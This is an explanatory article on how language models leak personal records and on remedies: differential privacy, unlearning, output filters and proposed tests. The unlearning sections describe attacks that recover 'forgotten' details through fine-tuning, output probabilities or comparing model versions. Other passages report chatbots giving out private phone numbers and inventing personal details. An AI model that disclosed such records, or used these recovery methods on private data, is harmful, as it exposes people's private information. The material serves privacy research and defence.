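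Petrini also mentions that Meta's assistant in WhatsApp has given out a private individual's number in place of a company's, and that Google's AI summaries have shown fake customer service numbers that scammers had put on the web. When a number is planted, the search tool works normally but the page it finds is false. The remedy is to rely on the company's own website, which would also have prevented some of the calls to the engineer.

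### Frequency and fixes

None of these reports shows how often chatbots disclose personal details. People usually find out only if a stranger contacts them and says where they got the number, so most disclosures probably go unnoticed. Journalists also choose striking cases. Eight people contacted the engineer, but nobody outside the companies knows how many others saw his number without calling, or how many asked the same questions and got a correct answer.

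The Grok test at least lets us estimate a rate. Grok gave current addresses for 10 of 33 names, or 30 percent. With so few names, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 17 to 47 percent, and even that range assumes the journalists chose a representative set of names.

The marketing agency Seer Interactive has a larger count, but it counts wrong phone numbers given for brands. *AI Models Provide Incorrect Phone Numbers 36% of the Time* covers seven models' answers to 178 questions. The agency also reports accuracy of 68 percent for ChatGPT, the worst model, and 89 percent for Gemini, the best. The 36 percent in the title must use a different measure, because an accuracy of 68 percent would mean that even the worst model was wrong only 32 percent of the time. A wrong company number may also be out of service or belong to another office, so the error rate is weak evidence of the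 risk to private people.

Case reports are also poor evidence of whether a fix worked. Grok gave out home addresses in the test that Futurism published in December 2025, but in May 2026 it refused to give Novak's phone number even after he claimed it was a matter of life and death. xAI may have tightened its rules in between, but Grok may also have refused because Novak wanted a phone number rather than an address, because he is a journalist, or because it recognized that he was asking about himself. Similarly, if the engineer's phone stops ringing, Google may have blocked the number, a new model may invent a different one, or fewer people may be asking. To establish that a fix worked, someone would have to send the same requests many times before and after the change.

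### Measuring the influence of a passage

Researchers with full access to a model can trace an answer more precisely, using the measure that Flemings and colleagues call context influence. Suppose an assistant has retrieved a web page about Maria Keller's hospital bill and answers that she owes "$4,310". For simplicity, treat the amount as a single token. The influence of the page is the difference between the natural logarithms of the answer's probability with and without it, ignoring the sign:

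| Situation | Probability of "$4,310" with the page | Probability without it | Influence |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model has never seen the bill, and the page gives the amount | 0.90 | 0.0001 | 9.1 |
| The model memorized the bill, and the page gives the amount | 0.90 | 0.60 | 0.4 |
| The model memorized the bill, but the page says $3,560 | 0.01 | 0.60 | 4.1 |

In the first row, the page makes the answer 9,000 times as likely (a natural logarithm of about 9.1). In the second row, it makes the answer only 1.5 times as likely, because the model would probably have given it anyway. Someone who checked only whether the answer matched the page would report the same leak in both cases. Flemings and colleagues show that this check can overstate how much leaks from the context.

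In the third row, the page makes "$4,310" sixty times less likely, so if the model still gives that answer, it does so from memory, despite the page. The influence is still high because the formula doesn't distinguish increases in probability from decreases. To trace a source, a tester should therefore also check whether the passage raised or lowered the probability.

The formula comes from differential privacy, which limits this kind of ratio for every possible passage and answer. Context influence measures the ratio for a single passage and answer. It indicates how confidently an observer could infer that the passage was in the context. Flemings and colleagues find that context influence tends to be larger when the passage contains information unlike what the model learned in training, as a private person's bill usually does.

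Developers can adjust how a model chooses its words so that it follows the context more closely and contradicts it less. In the same analysis, the influence of each passage grows in proportion to this adjustment. A developer who uses it to reduce invented details may therefore make the model leak more of what users supply. The experiments used news articles and biomedical questions, so they don't show how much private information this would expose.

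For a phone number, the same comparison would show whether the search results produced it. If the number is just as likely without them, it came from the weights, but context influence can't show whether the model had stored the number or invented it. Checking that requires the training data, or a comparison with a model trained on other data, like the one Ghosh and colleagues made.

### When the supplied text is silent

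A model may also fill the gap from memory when a document in its context doesn't answer the question. *When the Text Is Silent* (Wang and Song, 2026) tested this with three commercial models and the names of 995 well-known public figures. Each name was given to an ordinary person in a short text, and the model was asked for the person's occupation, age, country and gender. The model had to use only what the text stated or clearly implied, and otherwise answer that it could not tell. Some texts gave no relevant information, such as one about someone who had joined a community choir. The same texts with made-up names served as a control.

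When the text didn't include the information, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna gave the famous person's occupation 17.0 percentage points more often for a famous name than for a made-up one. The differences were 14.9 points for age and 6.8 for country. Of the labels the text didn't support, 98.6 percent were true of the famous namesake, so checking them against an encyclopedia would have found almost no errors.

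When the text contradicted what the models had memorized, for example by giving a film star's name to a 58-year-old plumber in Winnipeg, none of the three ever chose the memorized fact. *Memory vs. Context?* seems to conflict with this, since it found that larger models lean more towards memorized answers. The task may explain the difference. Wang and Song told the models to rely on the text, and the plumber is easy to accept as a different person with the same name.

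Pressure to answer made the problem worse. A warning that inaccurate annotators would be removed from the project raised the rate of remembered answers by 8.7 points, and a bonus for specific answers raised it by 12.4. A business that tells its chatbot always to give customers a definite answer might similarly increase the rate of remembered answers, including phone numbers.

Two simple measures eliminated the remembered answers: reminding the model that the person might share a name with a public figure, and replacing the name with a neutral label. Both involved trade-offs when the model had to identify gender.

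The effect appeared only for people the models recognized, so a model is unlikely to fill gaps in Maria's bill this way unless she shares her name with a celebrity. In that case, a summary for her landlord might include the celebrity's age or occupation, and he would have no reason to doubt it.

Models also make up details to fill gaps. In *The Personalization Mirage*, Sun, Zhang and Sheng (2026) gave 12 models three facts about each of 150 fictional users, then set tasks such as writing a dating profile or choosing a birthday gift. Depending on the model, 35 to 49 percent of the claims about the users were stereotypes or had no basis. The average share was 27 percent for concrete tasks such as choosing a gift and 59 percent for imaginative ones such as describing the user's apartment.

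In a pilot, the models also kept a memory profile over eight rounds of conversation. Most of them added inferred details in every round, and those that added the most rarely removed any. The pilot had only two users, and its instructions told the models to preserve earlier details, but it shows how an invented record can come to look like one the user supplied. Once the software has saved a guess about someone's health, a later check will correctly find that an answer repeating it came from the context, even though the user never said it. To find where the guess originated, an investigator has to go back to the conversation in which the model saved it.

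### Naming the subject of an anonymised record

The missing part of a document may also be the person's name. Suppose someone finds Maria's hospital bill with her name cut off, pastes it into a chatbot and asks whose it is. The possession argument applies to the charges but not to her name, which the user does not have. A correct answer would tell a stranger that Maria has the illness.

The model could produce a name in any of the three ways. It is least likely to recall Maria's name from its weights, since its training data may have included the bill only once and models often fail to recall a name when given a fact about the person. Web search is a greater risk. Suppose the hospital issued 2,000 bills that month, 40 of them for the same treatment and only one of those for $4,310. The remaining details then identify the bill, and a search for them could lead to the leaked copy with her name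 on it. The model could also guess a name and attribute Maria's diagnosis to someone who never had it.

A model should therefore help with the contents of the bill but should not name the patient or search for her. As with a rumour, it should give the same refusal whether or not it could supply a name. OpenAI's exception for supplied content leads to the same result, because the exception does not cover inferring missing parts.

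Removing a name does not make a record anonymous if the other details still identify one person. Yang and colleagues' MemJoin benchmark showed that a model can combine harmless-looking details from separate conversations to work out a secret. The success of name masking in Wang and Song's study does not show otherwise, because their texts described fictional people and there was no real patient to identify.

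A hospital that wants to share anonymised records could first check them using the idea behind context influence, on a model it runs itself. If the model gives Maria's name a probability of 0.40 with the full text and 0.02 without the admission date, the date helps identify her, and the hospital should remove it or make it less exact. Checking one detail at a time is not enough, because the amount or the treatment might help identify her in place of the date. The hospital would have to test removing details in combination, then repeat the check with web search, because a record the model can't link to a patient may still match a page online.

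A model should not refuse to identify the subject of a document if that person is meant to be known, for example when a user pastes part of a minister's published declaration of shareholdings without the name.

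## Keeping personal records out of the weights and removing them afterwards

It is best to remove Maria Keller's hospital bill from the data before training, because a model cannot recall a bill it was never trained on. After training, a developer has to change the weights or block the answer, and both are less reliable.

### Filtering and deduplication

Software finds personal details most easily when they have a fixed format, as card numbers and email addresses do. A diagnosis in the middle of a sentence is harder to spot. *VaultGemma* (Sinha, Mesnard and colleagues, 2025) reports that Google's filters for the 13 trillion tokens used to train its Gemma 2 model removed certain personal information and other sensitive data. *PrivUn* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes finding every sensitive item in a collection of web text as practically impossible, because private details are scattered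 through otherwise harmless text.

The Japanese web corpus contains an estimated 86,000 sensitive texts among 184 million. A filter that caught 99 percent of the sensitive texts and wrongly flagged 1 percent of the rest would miss about 860 sensitive texts and discard 1.8 million harmless ones. Losing 1 percent of the training text would probably do the model little harm, so it makes sense to set the filter to remove too much. But the harmless texts it discards will tend to resemble the sensitive ones. A filter that looks for medical histories will also remove patient forums and published case reports, which help a model answer medical questions.

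Deduplication, which removes repeated copies of a text, limits the damage from whatever the filter misses, since models recall a detail far more often when it appears dozens of times. But it doesn't remove the same fact when it appears in different texts. It would keep a scan of Maria's bill, a forum post that mentions the balance and a debt collector's notice, even though all three are about the same debt.

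Developers also repeat some documents on purpose so that the model learns more from good sources. In the training mixture Sinha and colleagues describe, a document could appear up to seven times, though documents from most sources appeared fewer than three times. If eight copies of a page in a favoured source remained after deduplication, the model could be trained on the text 56 times.

### Training with differential privacy

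Differential privacy limits how much any one piece of training data can affect the finished model, so it gives some protection even to records that no filter noticed. Let *D* and *D′* be two training sets that differ in one unit of data, and let *M* be a training procedure that involves some randomness. The procedure is differentially private if, for every set *S* of possible models,

$$P(M(D) \in S) \le e^{\varepsilon}\, P(M(D') \in S) + \delta$$

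and the same holds with *D* and *D′* exchanged. *S* could be all the models that complete "Maria Keller, balance due:" with "$4,310". The smaller ε is, the less difference her bill can make. The term δ is a tiny allowance for cases where the limit fails.

To achieve this, the developer changes how training adjusts the weights. At each step, the software computes the adjustment for each example and shrinks any that exceeds a fixed size. It then combines the adjustments and adds random noise. The size limit keeps any single example from changing the weights much, and the noise hides most of the change it does make.

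When Google released VaultGemma in 2025, it was the largest open model trained with differential privacy from the start, with one billion weights. Amer Sinha of Google still presented it as the example of differential privacy at production scale in the June 2026 talk *Private Tuning of LLMs in Practice* (Sinha, 2026). VaultGemma's privacy guarantee covers pretraining, so Tramèr and colleagues' objection to models that protect only their fine-tuning data does not apply to it.

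VaultGemma's ε is at most 2, which allows one unit to multiply a probability by about 7.4. The unit is a sequence of 1,024 tokens, and a repeated sequence counts as a separate unit. If Maria's balance appears in *k* sequences, the factor grows to $e^{k\varepsilon}$. Suppose that training without any of these sequences would have one chance in 10,000 of producing a model that completes her balance correctly. Ignoring δ, the guarantee then allows the following:

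| Sequences that contain the balance | Largest possible factor | Highest chance the guarantee allows |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7.4 | 0.07% |
| 2 | 55 | 0.5% |
| 3 | 403 | 4% |
| 5 | 22,026 | No limit |

These are worst cases, so the real chance may be far lower. But a fact that appears in five documents has no meaningful guarantee, even if the wording differs in each. To protect Maria herself, the developer would have to treat all text about her as one unit, and finding all that text is the same problem that makes filters fail.

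Sinha and colleagues also ran the memorization test Google used for Gemma 3 on about a million samples of the training data. They found that VaultGemma produced no exact or near copies, while every version of Gemma trained without the guarantee produced some.

The guarantee makes the model much weaker. On TriviaQA, a test of general knowledge, VaultGemma scored 11 percent, while Gemma 3, a model of the same size without the guarantee, scored 40 percent. On a set of easy science questions, they scored 52 and 71 percent. Sinha and colleagues liken VaultGemma's performance to that of ordinary models from about five years earlier. Factual knowledge probably suffers most because obscure facts and private details look alike in training, each appearing in only a few documents. Google Research's *VaultGemma* announcement adds that the noise makes training less stable and requires far larger batches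 of examples and more computing.

A model trained with differential privacy may also invent more facts. *The Privacy-Hallucination Tradeoff in Differentially Private Language Models* (2026) reports average factual accuracy on topics in artificial intelligence of 43 percent for VaultGemma, the private model, and 52 percent for Gemma 3. On science topics, the figures are 40 and 50 percent. The two models also differ in design and training recipe, so privacy may not explain the whole gap. Still, a model that cannot recall Maria's illness may make one up, which can also hurt her.

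As Xu, Du and colleagues (2026) point out in *Machine Unlearning for Large Language Models*, differential privacy limits the influence of training data but does not carry out a later request to delete a particular record.

### How unlearning works

Unlearning changes a trained model so that it behaves as if chosen data had never been in its training set. The data to remove is the *forget set*, and the rest of the training data is the *retain set*. The ideal result is the model the developer would get by retraining from scratch on the retain set alone. Retraining a large model for every request would cost far too much, so most methods adjust the existing weights in an attempt to approximate that result.

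Xu and colleagues stress that matching a retrained model's answers to a list of test questions isn't enough to show that an unlearned model is close to it. A strict definition compares all the models that unlearning could produce with all those that retraining could produce. They also note that a removal request may not identify the documents the model learned from. If Maria asks a company to remove her bill and it finds one copy but misses two, its forget set, the data to be unlearned, is incomplete before unlearning begins.

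Fan, Wang and colleagues (2027), in *Large Language Model Unlearning Under the Microscope*, give the general objective as

$$\min_{\theta}\ \ell_f(\theta; D_f) + \lambda\, \ell_r(\theta; D_r)$$

where θ stands for the weights, $D_f$ for the forget set and $D_r$ for the retain set. The first term is low when the model has forgotten, and the second is low when it still does well on everything else. The number λ sets the balance between them.

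The simplest method, *gradient ascent*, computes the change to the weights that would lower the model's loss, as in ordinary training, and then makes the opposite change. The loss is the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gives to the correct next token. If the model gives "$4,310" a probability of 0.60, the loss is 0.5. When gradient ascent has lowered the probability to 0.01, the loss is 4.6, and at 0.0001 it is 9.2.

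The loss has no upper limit, so the method has no built-in stopping point. Each step also changes weights that the model uses for other text, and Fan and colleagues note that the model often collapses. Developers can counter this by training normally on the retain set at the same time, or by penalizing changes in the model's output probabilities on that set.

*Negative preference optimization*, or NPO, has a built-in brake. It compares the current probability of the unwanted answer with its probability before unlearning began. If *r* is the first divided by the second, the forget term for one answer is

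$$\ell_{\text{NPO}} = \frac{2}{\beta}\log\left(1 + r^{\beta}\right)$$

and each step pushes the probability down with a strength, relative to gradient ascent, of

$$w = \frac{2r^{\beta}}{1 + r^{\beta}}$$

At the start *r* is 1, so *w* is 1 and the two methods make equally large updates. With β set to 1, once the probability of "$4,310" has fallen from 0.60 to 0.006, *r* is 0.01 and *w* is only 0.02. The updates have almost stopped by then, which limits damage to the rest of the model. With a smaller β, they shrink later. At 0.1, the value Chen and colleagues used, *w* would still be 0.77 at the same point.

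Some other methods train the model to reply "I don't know" to questions about the forget set, rather than targeting the answer's probability in this way. Another such method, RMU, pushes the values the model computes internally for the forget set towards a random direction.

### Recovering details that a model had "forgotten"

In *On the Recoverability of Private Information Unlearning in Large Language Models*, Hu, Tian and colleagues (2026) tested whether such methods erase a detail or only hide it. They invented 400 people by pairing each of 20 first names with 20 different surnames. Each person had a birth year, a blood type, a Canadian postcode and a nine-digit social insurance number. Each detail had four differently worded questions, for a total of 6,400 question-answer pairs. They fine-tuned two open models, with seven and eight billion weights, until the models had memorized the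 answers.

The researchers then tried to remove one kind of detail at a time. The forget set covered 20 people for birth years and blood types, but only five for postcodes and insurance numbers. The retain set was ten times as large. They compared five methods: plain gradient ascent, gradient ascent with normal training on the retain set, gradient ascent with a penalty for changed probabilities, NPO, and training to give replies such as "I don't know".

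When asked directly, many of the models appeared to have lost the details, and some produced only strings of repeated digits. The researchers then examined the probabilities the models assigned to the characters that could occur in each detail. In models unlearned by gradient ascent, the *least* likely characters often made up the correct answer. The version with the penalty revealed no postcodes when asked, but this procedure recovered up to 97 percent of them. Lowering a fact's probability can leave a trace because the true answer may become less likely than wrong answers that the training did not target.

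The 97 percent probably refers to characters rather than whole postcodes, because the study scored postcodes by the share of wrong characters. Five people with four questions each give only 20 complete answers, which cannot produce a rate of 97 percent.

For two kinds of detail, Hu and colleagues give error scores from 0 for a correct answer to 1 for a completely wrong one:

| Method | Birth year, asked directly | Birth year, from probabilities | Insurance number, asked directly | Insurance number, from probabilities |
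|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient ascent | 1.00 | 0.32 | 0.87 | 0.36 |
| Gradient ascent with training on the retain set | 0.69 | 0.44 | 0.93 | 0.16 |
| Gradient ascent with penalty | 0.85 | 0.07 | 1.00 | 0.11 |
| NPO | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.87 | 0.84 |

Training the model to say "I don't know" also did badly, because the model learned to decline while the birth years stayed in its weights. When the researchers chose the most likely characters, the error for birth years in the seven-billion-parameter model fell from 0.82 to 0.03.

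NPO did better than you would think from its scores. A random guess between 1975 and 2005 would have an average error of about 0.49, so we would expect a score of 0.50 from a model that had never seen the birth year. A score of 1.00 is worse than guessing, which is a sign that someone has tampered with the answer. NPO still left some traces. When the researchers had the model list many candidate postcodes, its best candidate was closer to the truth than the best of the same number of random ones. A fairer comparison would have been the same search on a model trained without the data, but they did not report one.

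The main procedure recovered essentially nothing from a model fine-tuned without the forgotten details, so the details it recovered from the other models must have come from their weights.

This kind of recovery requires the model's full output probabilities, which someone using a chat window does not have. It mainly threatens models whose weights are public, and it would help a regulator check a company's claim. The test was also artificial in that the researchers trained the model on the same facts for 30 rounds. A bill that appeared once in the training data may be easier to remove, or the model may never have memorized it.

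### Shallow forgetting and related records

Chen and colleagues fine-tuned a three-billion-weight Llama model to memorize news articles and real contact details from the Enron emails, then compared 19 methods for unlearning the contact details. They asked each unlearned model for the details directly, then with similar questions and answers in the context, and then after briefly fine-tuning it on 50 examples. The table shows how many details they recovered when each method was given a fifth of the private data to unlearn. The last column scores the model's answers to questions about the news articles.

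| Model | Asked directly | With examples | After fine-tuning | News score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before unlearning | 14.5% | 29.9% | 60.6% | 27.4 |
| Trained without the private data | 0.02% | 5.0% | 13.1% | 26.7 |
| Gradient ascent | 0.5% | 0.5% | 54.3% | 26.7 |
| NPO | 0.5% | 0.2% | 56.8% | 23.8 |
| Trained to say "I don't know" | 16.7% | 32.6% | 67.7% | 29.0 |
| RMU | 0% | 0% | 18.3% | 8.4 |

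Gradient ascent and NPO seem to work very well until someone fine-tunes the model, which then produces many of the details again. Some of this recovery is guesswork. The second row shows that a model that never saw the details still produced 13 percent of them after fine-tuning, presumably because email addresses follow patterns. Only memory explains the remaining 40 or so percentage points. RMU came close to the ideal, but it ruined the model's answers about the news.

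Chen and colleagues call this pattern *shallow forgetting*. They compared the values each layer computes before and after unlearning and found that NPO left them almost unchanged until layer 24 of 28. The earlier layers apparently still hold the information, so a little training can reconnect it to the output. This fits Hochman and colleagues' finding that a model can usually retrieve a fact through more than one set of layers. Chen and colleagues' own method changes the values from layer 20 onwards. It reduced recovery after fine-tuning to between 30 and 34 percent without lowering the news score.

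*Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks* (Xiao, Xu and colleagues, 2026) offers a related explanation. Unlearning mostly shifts a model's internal values along a few directions that many texts share, and later training easily shifts them back. Shifting the values along other directions made forgetting last longer in tests on hazardous technical knowledge, but the paper did not test private records.

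Unlearning also affected people who were not in the forget set. With one version of gradient ascent, fine-tuning brought back 53.1 percent of the details the method had targeted and 53.3 percent of those it had not. Chen and colleagues found that the spread of forgetting correlated strongly (0.73 for gradient ascent) with how similarly two records would change the weights in training, but not with the network of who had emailed whom.

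Some of this may have a simpler explanation. Every question in the Enron test had the same form, and the retain set contained only news, so a method could have weakened the model's answers to that form of question, whoever it named. Either way, the effect is welcome if all the affected records are private. It is a problem for a hospital that removes Maria's bill from a model but needs the model to recall other patients' records accurately.

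### Weaknesses in unlearning tests

Most unlearning tests consist only of questions to the model. Chen and colleagues criticize the best-known benchmarks for ignoring people who try to recover deleted records, and their results show how much this omission matters. Xu and colleagues point out that a model can refuse to state a fact it still holds, so a refusal does not show that the fact has been removed.

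Fan and colleagues argue that multiple-choice questions overstate how well unlearning worked and hide damage to the model's writing. Chen and colleagues' results for RMU illustrate the second problem. The model's score on MMLU, a standard multiple-choice test, fell by only two points, while its score for freely written answers about the news fell by more than two thirds.

Another weakness is that many benchmarks start by fine-tuning a model to memorize the material it will later have to forget. Fan and colleagues found that this step alone can substantially reduce a model's general ability, which makes it hard to tell how much of the loss comes from unlearning. They instead study the unlearning of hazardous knowledge, which models already have from pretraining. Using pretrained knowledge is less useful for privacy research, because testers rarely know which private records a model learned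 from the web.

Unlearning can also leak data. *Towards Benchmarking Privacy Vulnerabilities in Selective Forgetting with Large Language Models* (Qian, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) reviews attacks that compare a model before and after unlearning. Someone with both versions can use the differences to infer what the developer removed, and some attacks can reconstruct the removed data. Maria's request to be forgotten could therefore draw attention to her bill. The danger is greatest when the weights are public, because people who downloaded the old version can keep it.

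### Hiding a record at the output

A developer can leave the record in the weights but stop the model from stating it. Refusal training teaches the model to decline, and an output filter checks each answer before the user sees it. Both require much less work than unlearning and can take effect quickly. Hu and colleagues do not count instructions or changes to how a model picks its words as removal, because anyone with the weights can run the model without them.

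*REDaCT* (2026) hides content effectively by the usual measures. A detector checks the model's output for content the model is meant to forget, and the model replaces any it finds with a short refusal. In the tests, none of this content reached a final answer. General performance stayed within 0.016 of the original score of 0.787, and response times rose by 5.9 percent for questions about the forget set and 0.8 percent for others. The detector raised no false alarms on the retain set.

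That precision weakens a person's privacy. If the system refuses only when it detects a real record, each refusal confirms that a record exists. A filter for personal records should therefore also trigger on the kind of question, so that the refusal is the same whether or not the model has an answer.

A filter that blocks particular details has two further problems. The company needs some version of Maria's diagnosis to compare answers with, so it may end up storing the sensitive information it is trying to suppress. And a filter that checks only the answer cannot distinguish between sources of "$4,310", so it would block the amount even when Maria pastes in her own bill and asks what she owes.

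### When the record comes back through the context

Removing a record from the weights does not stop a model from using it when someone supplies it again. *UnUnlearning* (Shumailov, Hayes and colleagues, 2024) describes a developer who removes everything about tigers from a model but keeps its knowledge of cats, size and stripes, which it needs for other animals. A user who describes a tiger as a big, striped cat gives the model the concept back. The same would happen with a model that had never read about tigers, so even perfect unlearning would not prevent it. The paper concludes that developers who want to keep a model from helping with something dangerous also need to filter its inputs and outputs.

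They explicitly exclude unlearning for privacy from their argument. One can work out what a tiger is from its parts, but nobody can work out from general knowledge that Maria owes $4,310. Whoever supplies the amount already has it, so unlearning has not failed if the model then reads it from the page. Its purpose was to stop the model from telling people who did not have the bill.

Unlearning can remove the link between Maria and her illness, but it leaves the model able to interpret billing codes. If her landlord pastes a copy of her medical bill with the diagnosis blacked out and the code visible, the model can infer the illness as easily as before. Only rules about what the model may infer, and for whom, can prevent that.

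The record may also return through a saved memory or a web search, without anyone pasting it. Lin, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Can Agents Truly Forget?*, gave unlearned models a memory system and found that scores on questions about forgotten fictitious authors rose in five of six cases, in one case from 16.8 to 30.1. This is weak evidence that memory restored the facts, because the memory contained no record of the forgotten person, according to one of the paper's figure captions. The score counts words shared with the correct answer, so memories of other authors may have raised it by improving the style of the replies. Even so, a company that unlearns Maria's bill should also delete it from saved memories and exclude the leaked page from its search tool.

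Unlearning can also fail in the opposite way, by leaving a model unable to use a record even when it is supplied in the conversation. In *Forget to Know, Remember to Use*, Peng, Afshar and colleagues (2025) tested six unlearning methods on Gemma-2B and Qwen3-8B, using facts about fictitious authors. After unlearning, they asked about each fact twice, once with nothing in the context and once with the correct answer included. All six methods made the models worse at using the supplied answer. On Gemma, gradient ascent and RMU reduced performance to almost nothing.

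RMU failed by producing gibberish. A Gemma model unlearned with NPO was given text stating that an author had grown up in Karachi, but it answered fluently that she had grown up in Tokyo. The second kind of error is more dangerous for Maria, because she would see at once that gibberish was useless but might believe a wrong balance and pay it.

Peng and colleagues think the penalty on forgotten text spreads to any use of the same words, including reading them. Their remedy adds a third term to the unlearning objective:

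$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{(q,c)} \mathrm{KL}\big(p_{\theta}(\cdot \mid q, c)\ \big\|\ p_{0}(\cdot \mid q, c)\big)$$

Here *q* is a question, *c* a context that contains the answer, and *N* the number of such pairs. KL measures how far apart two sets of probabilities are and is zero when they match. The term keeps the unlearned model, $p_{\theta}$, close to the original model, $p_0$, when the fact is in the context. It does not apply when the fact is absent, so the model can still forget it.

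The table shows the share of full marks that a grading model gave the answers, without and with the extra term. The UNDIAL method trains the model towards altered answers.

| Method and model | Fact not supplied: without → with term | Fact supplied: without → with term |
|---|---|---|
| NPO, Gemma | 0.19 → 0.25 | 0.81 → 0.98 |
| NPO, Qwen | 0.14 → 0.20 | 0.84 → 0.95 |
| RMU, Gemma | 0.00 → 0.01 | 0.00 → 0.99 |
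| RMU, Qwen | 0.00 → 0.01 | 0.05 → 0.97 |
| UNDIAL, Gemma | 0.39 → 0.38 | 0.82 → 0.98 |
| UNDIAL, Qwen | 0.38 → 0.39 | 0.97 → 0.98 |

The models regained almost all of their ability to use a supplied fact. Peng and colleagues call the effect on forgetting marginal, which is fair for the average. With NPO, however, scores on facts that nobody had supplied rose by six points on both models, and a company removing medical records might not accept that increase. RMU with the extra term did best here, though Peng and colleagues did not check whether fine-tuning would bring the forgotten facts back.

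The repaired models also handled reworded facts and one that required simple reasoning. They did less well when the answer was in a long or contradictory passage, but still much better than models without the extra term. A real hospital bill, with its codes, part payments and several different totals, is more like those harder passages.

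## How to test whether a model treats both kinds of record well

To test whether a model is equally discreet with records learned in training and records supplied in a conversation, a tester has to put comparable records in the training data and in the conversation, then ask the same questions about both. Most published tests cover only one of the two sources, or note the model's answer without establishing where the information came from.

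### What developers publish

Developers report their own safety tests in system cards, documents that accompany a new model. OpenAI has published some figures on requests for personal data. OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) describes the method: a language model grades each answer, and the score is the share of answers that do not break OpenAI's policy. The same month, OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) gave these scores for two open models and two older closed ones:

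| Test of personal-data requests | gpt-oss-120b | gpt-oss-20b | o4-mini | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard test, "semi-restrictive" category | 96.7% | 94.7% | 97.5% | 96.7% |
| Standard test, "restricted" category | 99.6% | 97.8% | 95.5% | 97.8% |
| Production benchmark | 88.8% | 92.1% | 84.7% | 86.0% |

The production benchmark uses longer conversations that resemble real use, and all four models did worse on it. OpenAI considered the standard test too easy to show further progress and planned to stop publishing it.

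In December 2025, OpenAI's *Update to GPT-5 System Card* reported a personal-data score of 96.6 percent for GPT-5.2 Thinking, up from 93.1 percent for GPT-5.1 Thinking. The faster Instant versions of both models scored 100 percent. OpenAI built this benchmark around cases that earlier models had handled badly, so the error rates are not typical of ordinary use. The improvement may also come from a single prompt, since a set of 29 prompts with one failure for the newer model and two for the older would give these scores.

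These scores do not penalize refusals, so a model that declined every request mentioning a person would get 100 percent. They also do not show whether the model had anything to disclose, since a model that never saw a phone number passes just as easily as one that memorized the number and withheld it.

OpenAI's system cards from 2026 have less on the subject. The *GPT-5.4 Thinking System Card* has one table for difficult prompts and one for representative prompts, and neither has a row for personal data. The table for difficult prompts in the *GPT-5.6 System Card* also lacks one. The *GPT-6 Astra System Card* plots safe handling of harmful requests against helpfulness on legitimate ones, and reports that Astra did better than GPT-5.6 on both. A privacy test needs the same two measures, but Astra's result covers safety in general.

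Anthropic tests for a related problem, the use of models for tracking and surveillance. It updated its multi-turn tests in this area for Claude Sonnet 5 and describes the model's overall safety performance as comparable to that of Claude Sonnet 4.6. Sonnet 5 tends to raise concerns about the purpose of a request earlier in the conversation. These tests mainly cover misuse, where someone wants help following or monitoring a person, and the model may do harm without having memorized any records. Google's memorization tests on its Gemma models don't show what a chatbot would tell a stranger who asks.

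### Academic tests cover one route at a time

Extraction experiments test how a model handles records learned in training, while ConfAIde, PrivacyLens and CIMemories test how it handles records supplied in context. Hu and colleagues invented people for their unlearning study whose records existed only in the model's weights. *FORGETMENOT* (2026) audits what commercial assistants disclose from memory.

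No published study appears to have given a model the same private record both in training and in a conversation and compared what it disclosed. Peng and colleagues came closest in their work on unlearning, where they asked about the same fictitious authors with and without the answer in the context. But they measured whether a model could still use a fact, and none of their questions sought information that the asker should not have.

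### A matched test

A matched test could combine parts of these studies. What follows is a proposal, with invented results to show how the arithmetic works.

The tester writes 400 synthetic hospital bills for a made-up clinic, each with a name, a diagnosis, a balance and a random invoice number. The tester then splits the bills in half and makes two copies of a model. The first copy is trained on the first half and receives bills from the second half in its context. The second copy does the reverse. Each bill is therefore learned in training by one copy and supplied in context to the other, so neither copy gets the same bill both ways. In a third condition, the model retrieves the bills with a search tool that the tester controls.

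In the matched test, the clinic's software places the bill in the context, where the person asking cannot see it. A landlord who pastes the bill himself already has it, so a difference in the model's behaviour might be proper. The clinic also runs the search tool and trained the model on its bills, so the sender, recipient, data subject, type of information and transmission principle can be the same in all three conditions.

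Each bill comes with an appropriate and an inappropriate request, and two further requests serve as checks:

| Request | Who asks | Correct response |
|---|---|---|
| Inappropriate | A caller who says he is the patient's landlord asks what she owes and for what | Decline |
| Appropriate | A billing clerk, whom the clinic's software has identified, asks the same question | Give the balance and the diagnosis |
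| No record | The landlord asks about a made-up person who has no bill | Decline in the same words |
| Own paperwork | A patient pastes her own bill and asks what a code means | Explain the code |

The last request has no counterpart for records learned in training, so the tester should report its results separately. It is still essential, because a model could handle the first three requests perfectly and yet refuse to help a patient read her own bill.

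If the model refused the clerk's appropriate request for a stored bill, the test would count that as over-refusal, even though a literal reading of OpenAI's Model Spec requires the model to refuse. A developer who disagreed with that scoring could leave the row out, but keeping it would show how much useful work the rule prevents.

Inappropriate requests are harder to judge when the person asking cites someone else's real need. In one scenario from Ebead and colleagues, a university billing office needs a student's bank details to pay a refund, but a fellow student asks for them. One version states that the office requires the details, which lets the researchers test whether the wording of the need changes what the model shares. Similarly, a landlord could say that the clinic needs Maria's balance confirmed before it can agree to a payment plan. The clinic may really need this, but that doesn't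 entitle the landlord to the answer.

### Measures and a worked example

A record is *usable* if the model could disclose it. A supplied record is usable if the software placed it in the context, a retrieved record if the search returned it, and a stored record if the model can recall it. For each route *r*, let $U_r$ be the number of usable records, $W_r$ the number that the model discloses to the landlord, and $F_r$ the number that it withholds from the clerk. Then

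$$D_r = \frac{W_r}{U_r} \qquad\qquad O_r = \frac{F_r}{U_r} \qquad\qquad G = D_{\text{stored}} - D_{\text{supplied}}$$

where *D* is the wrongful disclosure rate, *O* the over-refusal rate and *G* the gap between routes. The tester can calculate the same gap for over-refusal. All these measures belong together, since a model that refuses everybody has no wrongful disclosures, no gap and an over-refusal rate of 100 percent.

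Suppose one copy of the model produces these results for inappropriate requests:

| | Stored records | Supplied records |
|---|---|---|
| Tested | 200 | 200 |
| Usable | 120 | 200 |
| Wrongly disclosed | 30 | 40 |
| Share of all records | 15% | 20% |
| Share of usable records | 25% | 20% |

Among the bills it could disclose, the model was less careful with those it learned in training than with those supplied in the conversation. It seems more careful with the stored bills as a share of all records only because it did not remember 80 of them and so could not disclose them. The clinic needs the 15 percent figure to judge how many patients are exposed today. The 25 percent figure is a better measure of the model's discretion and of the risk from a future model that remembers more.

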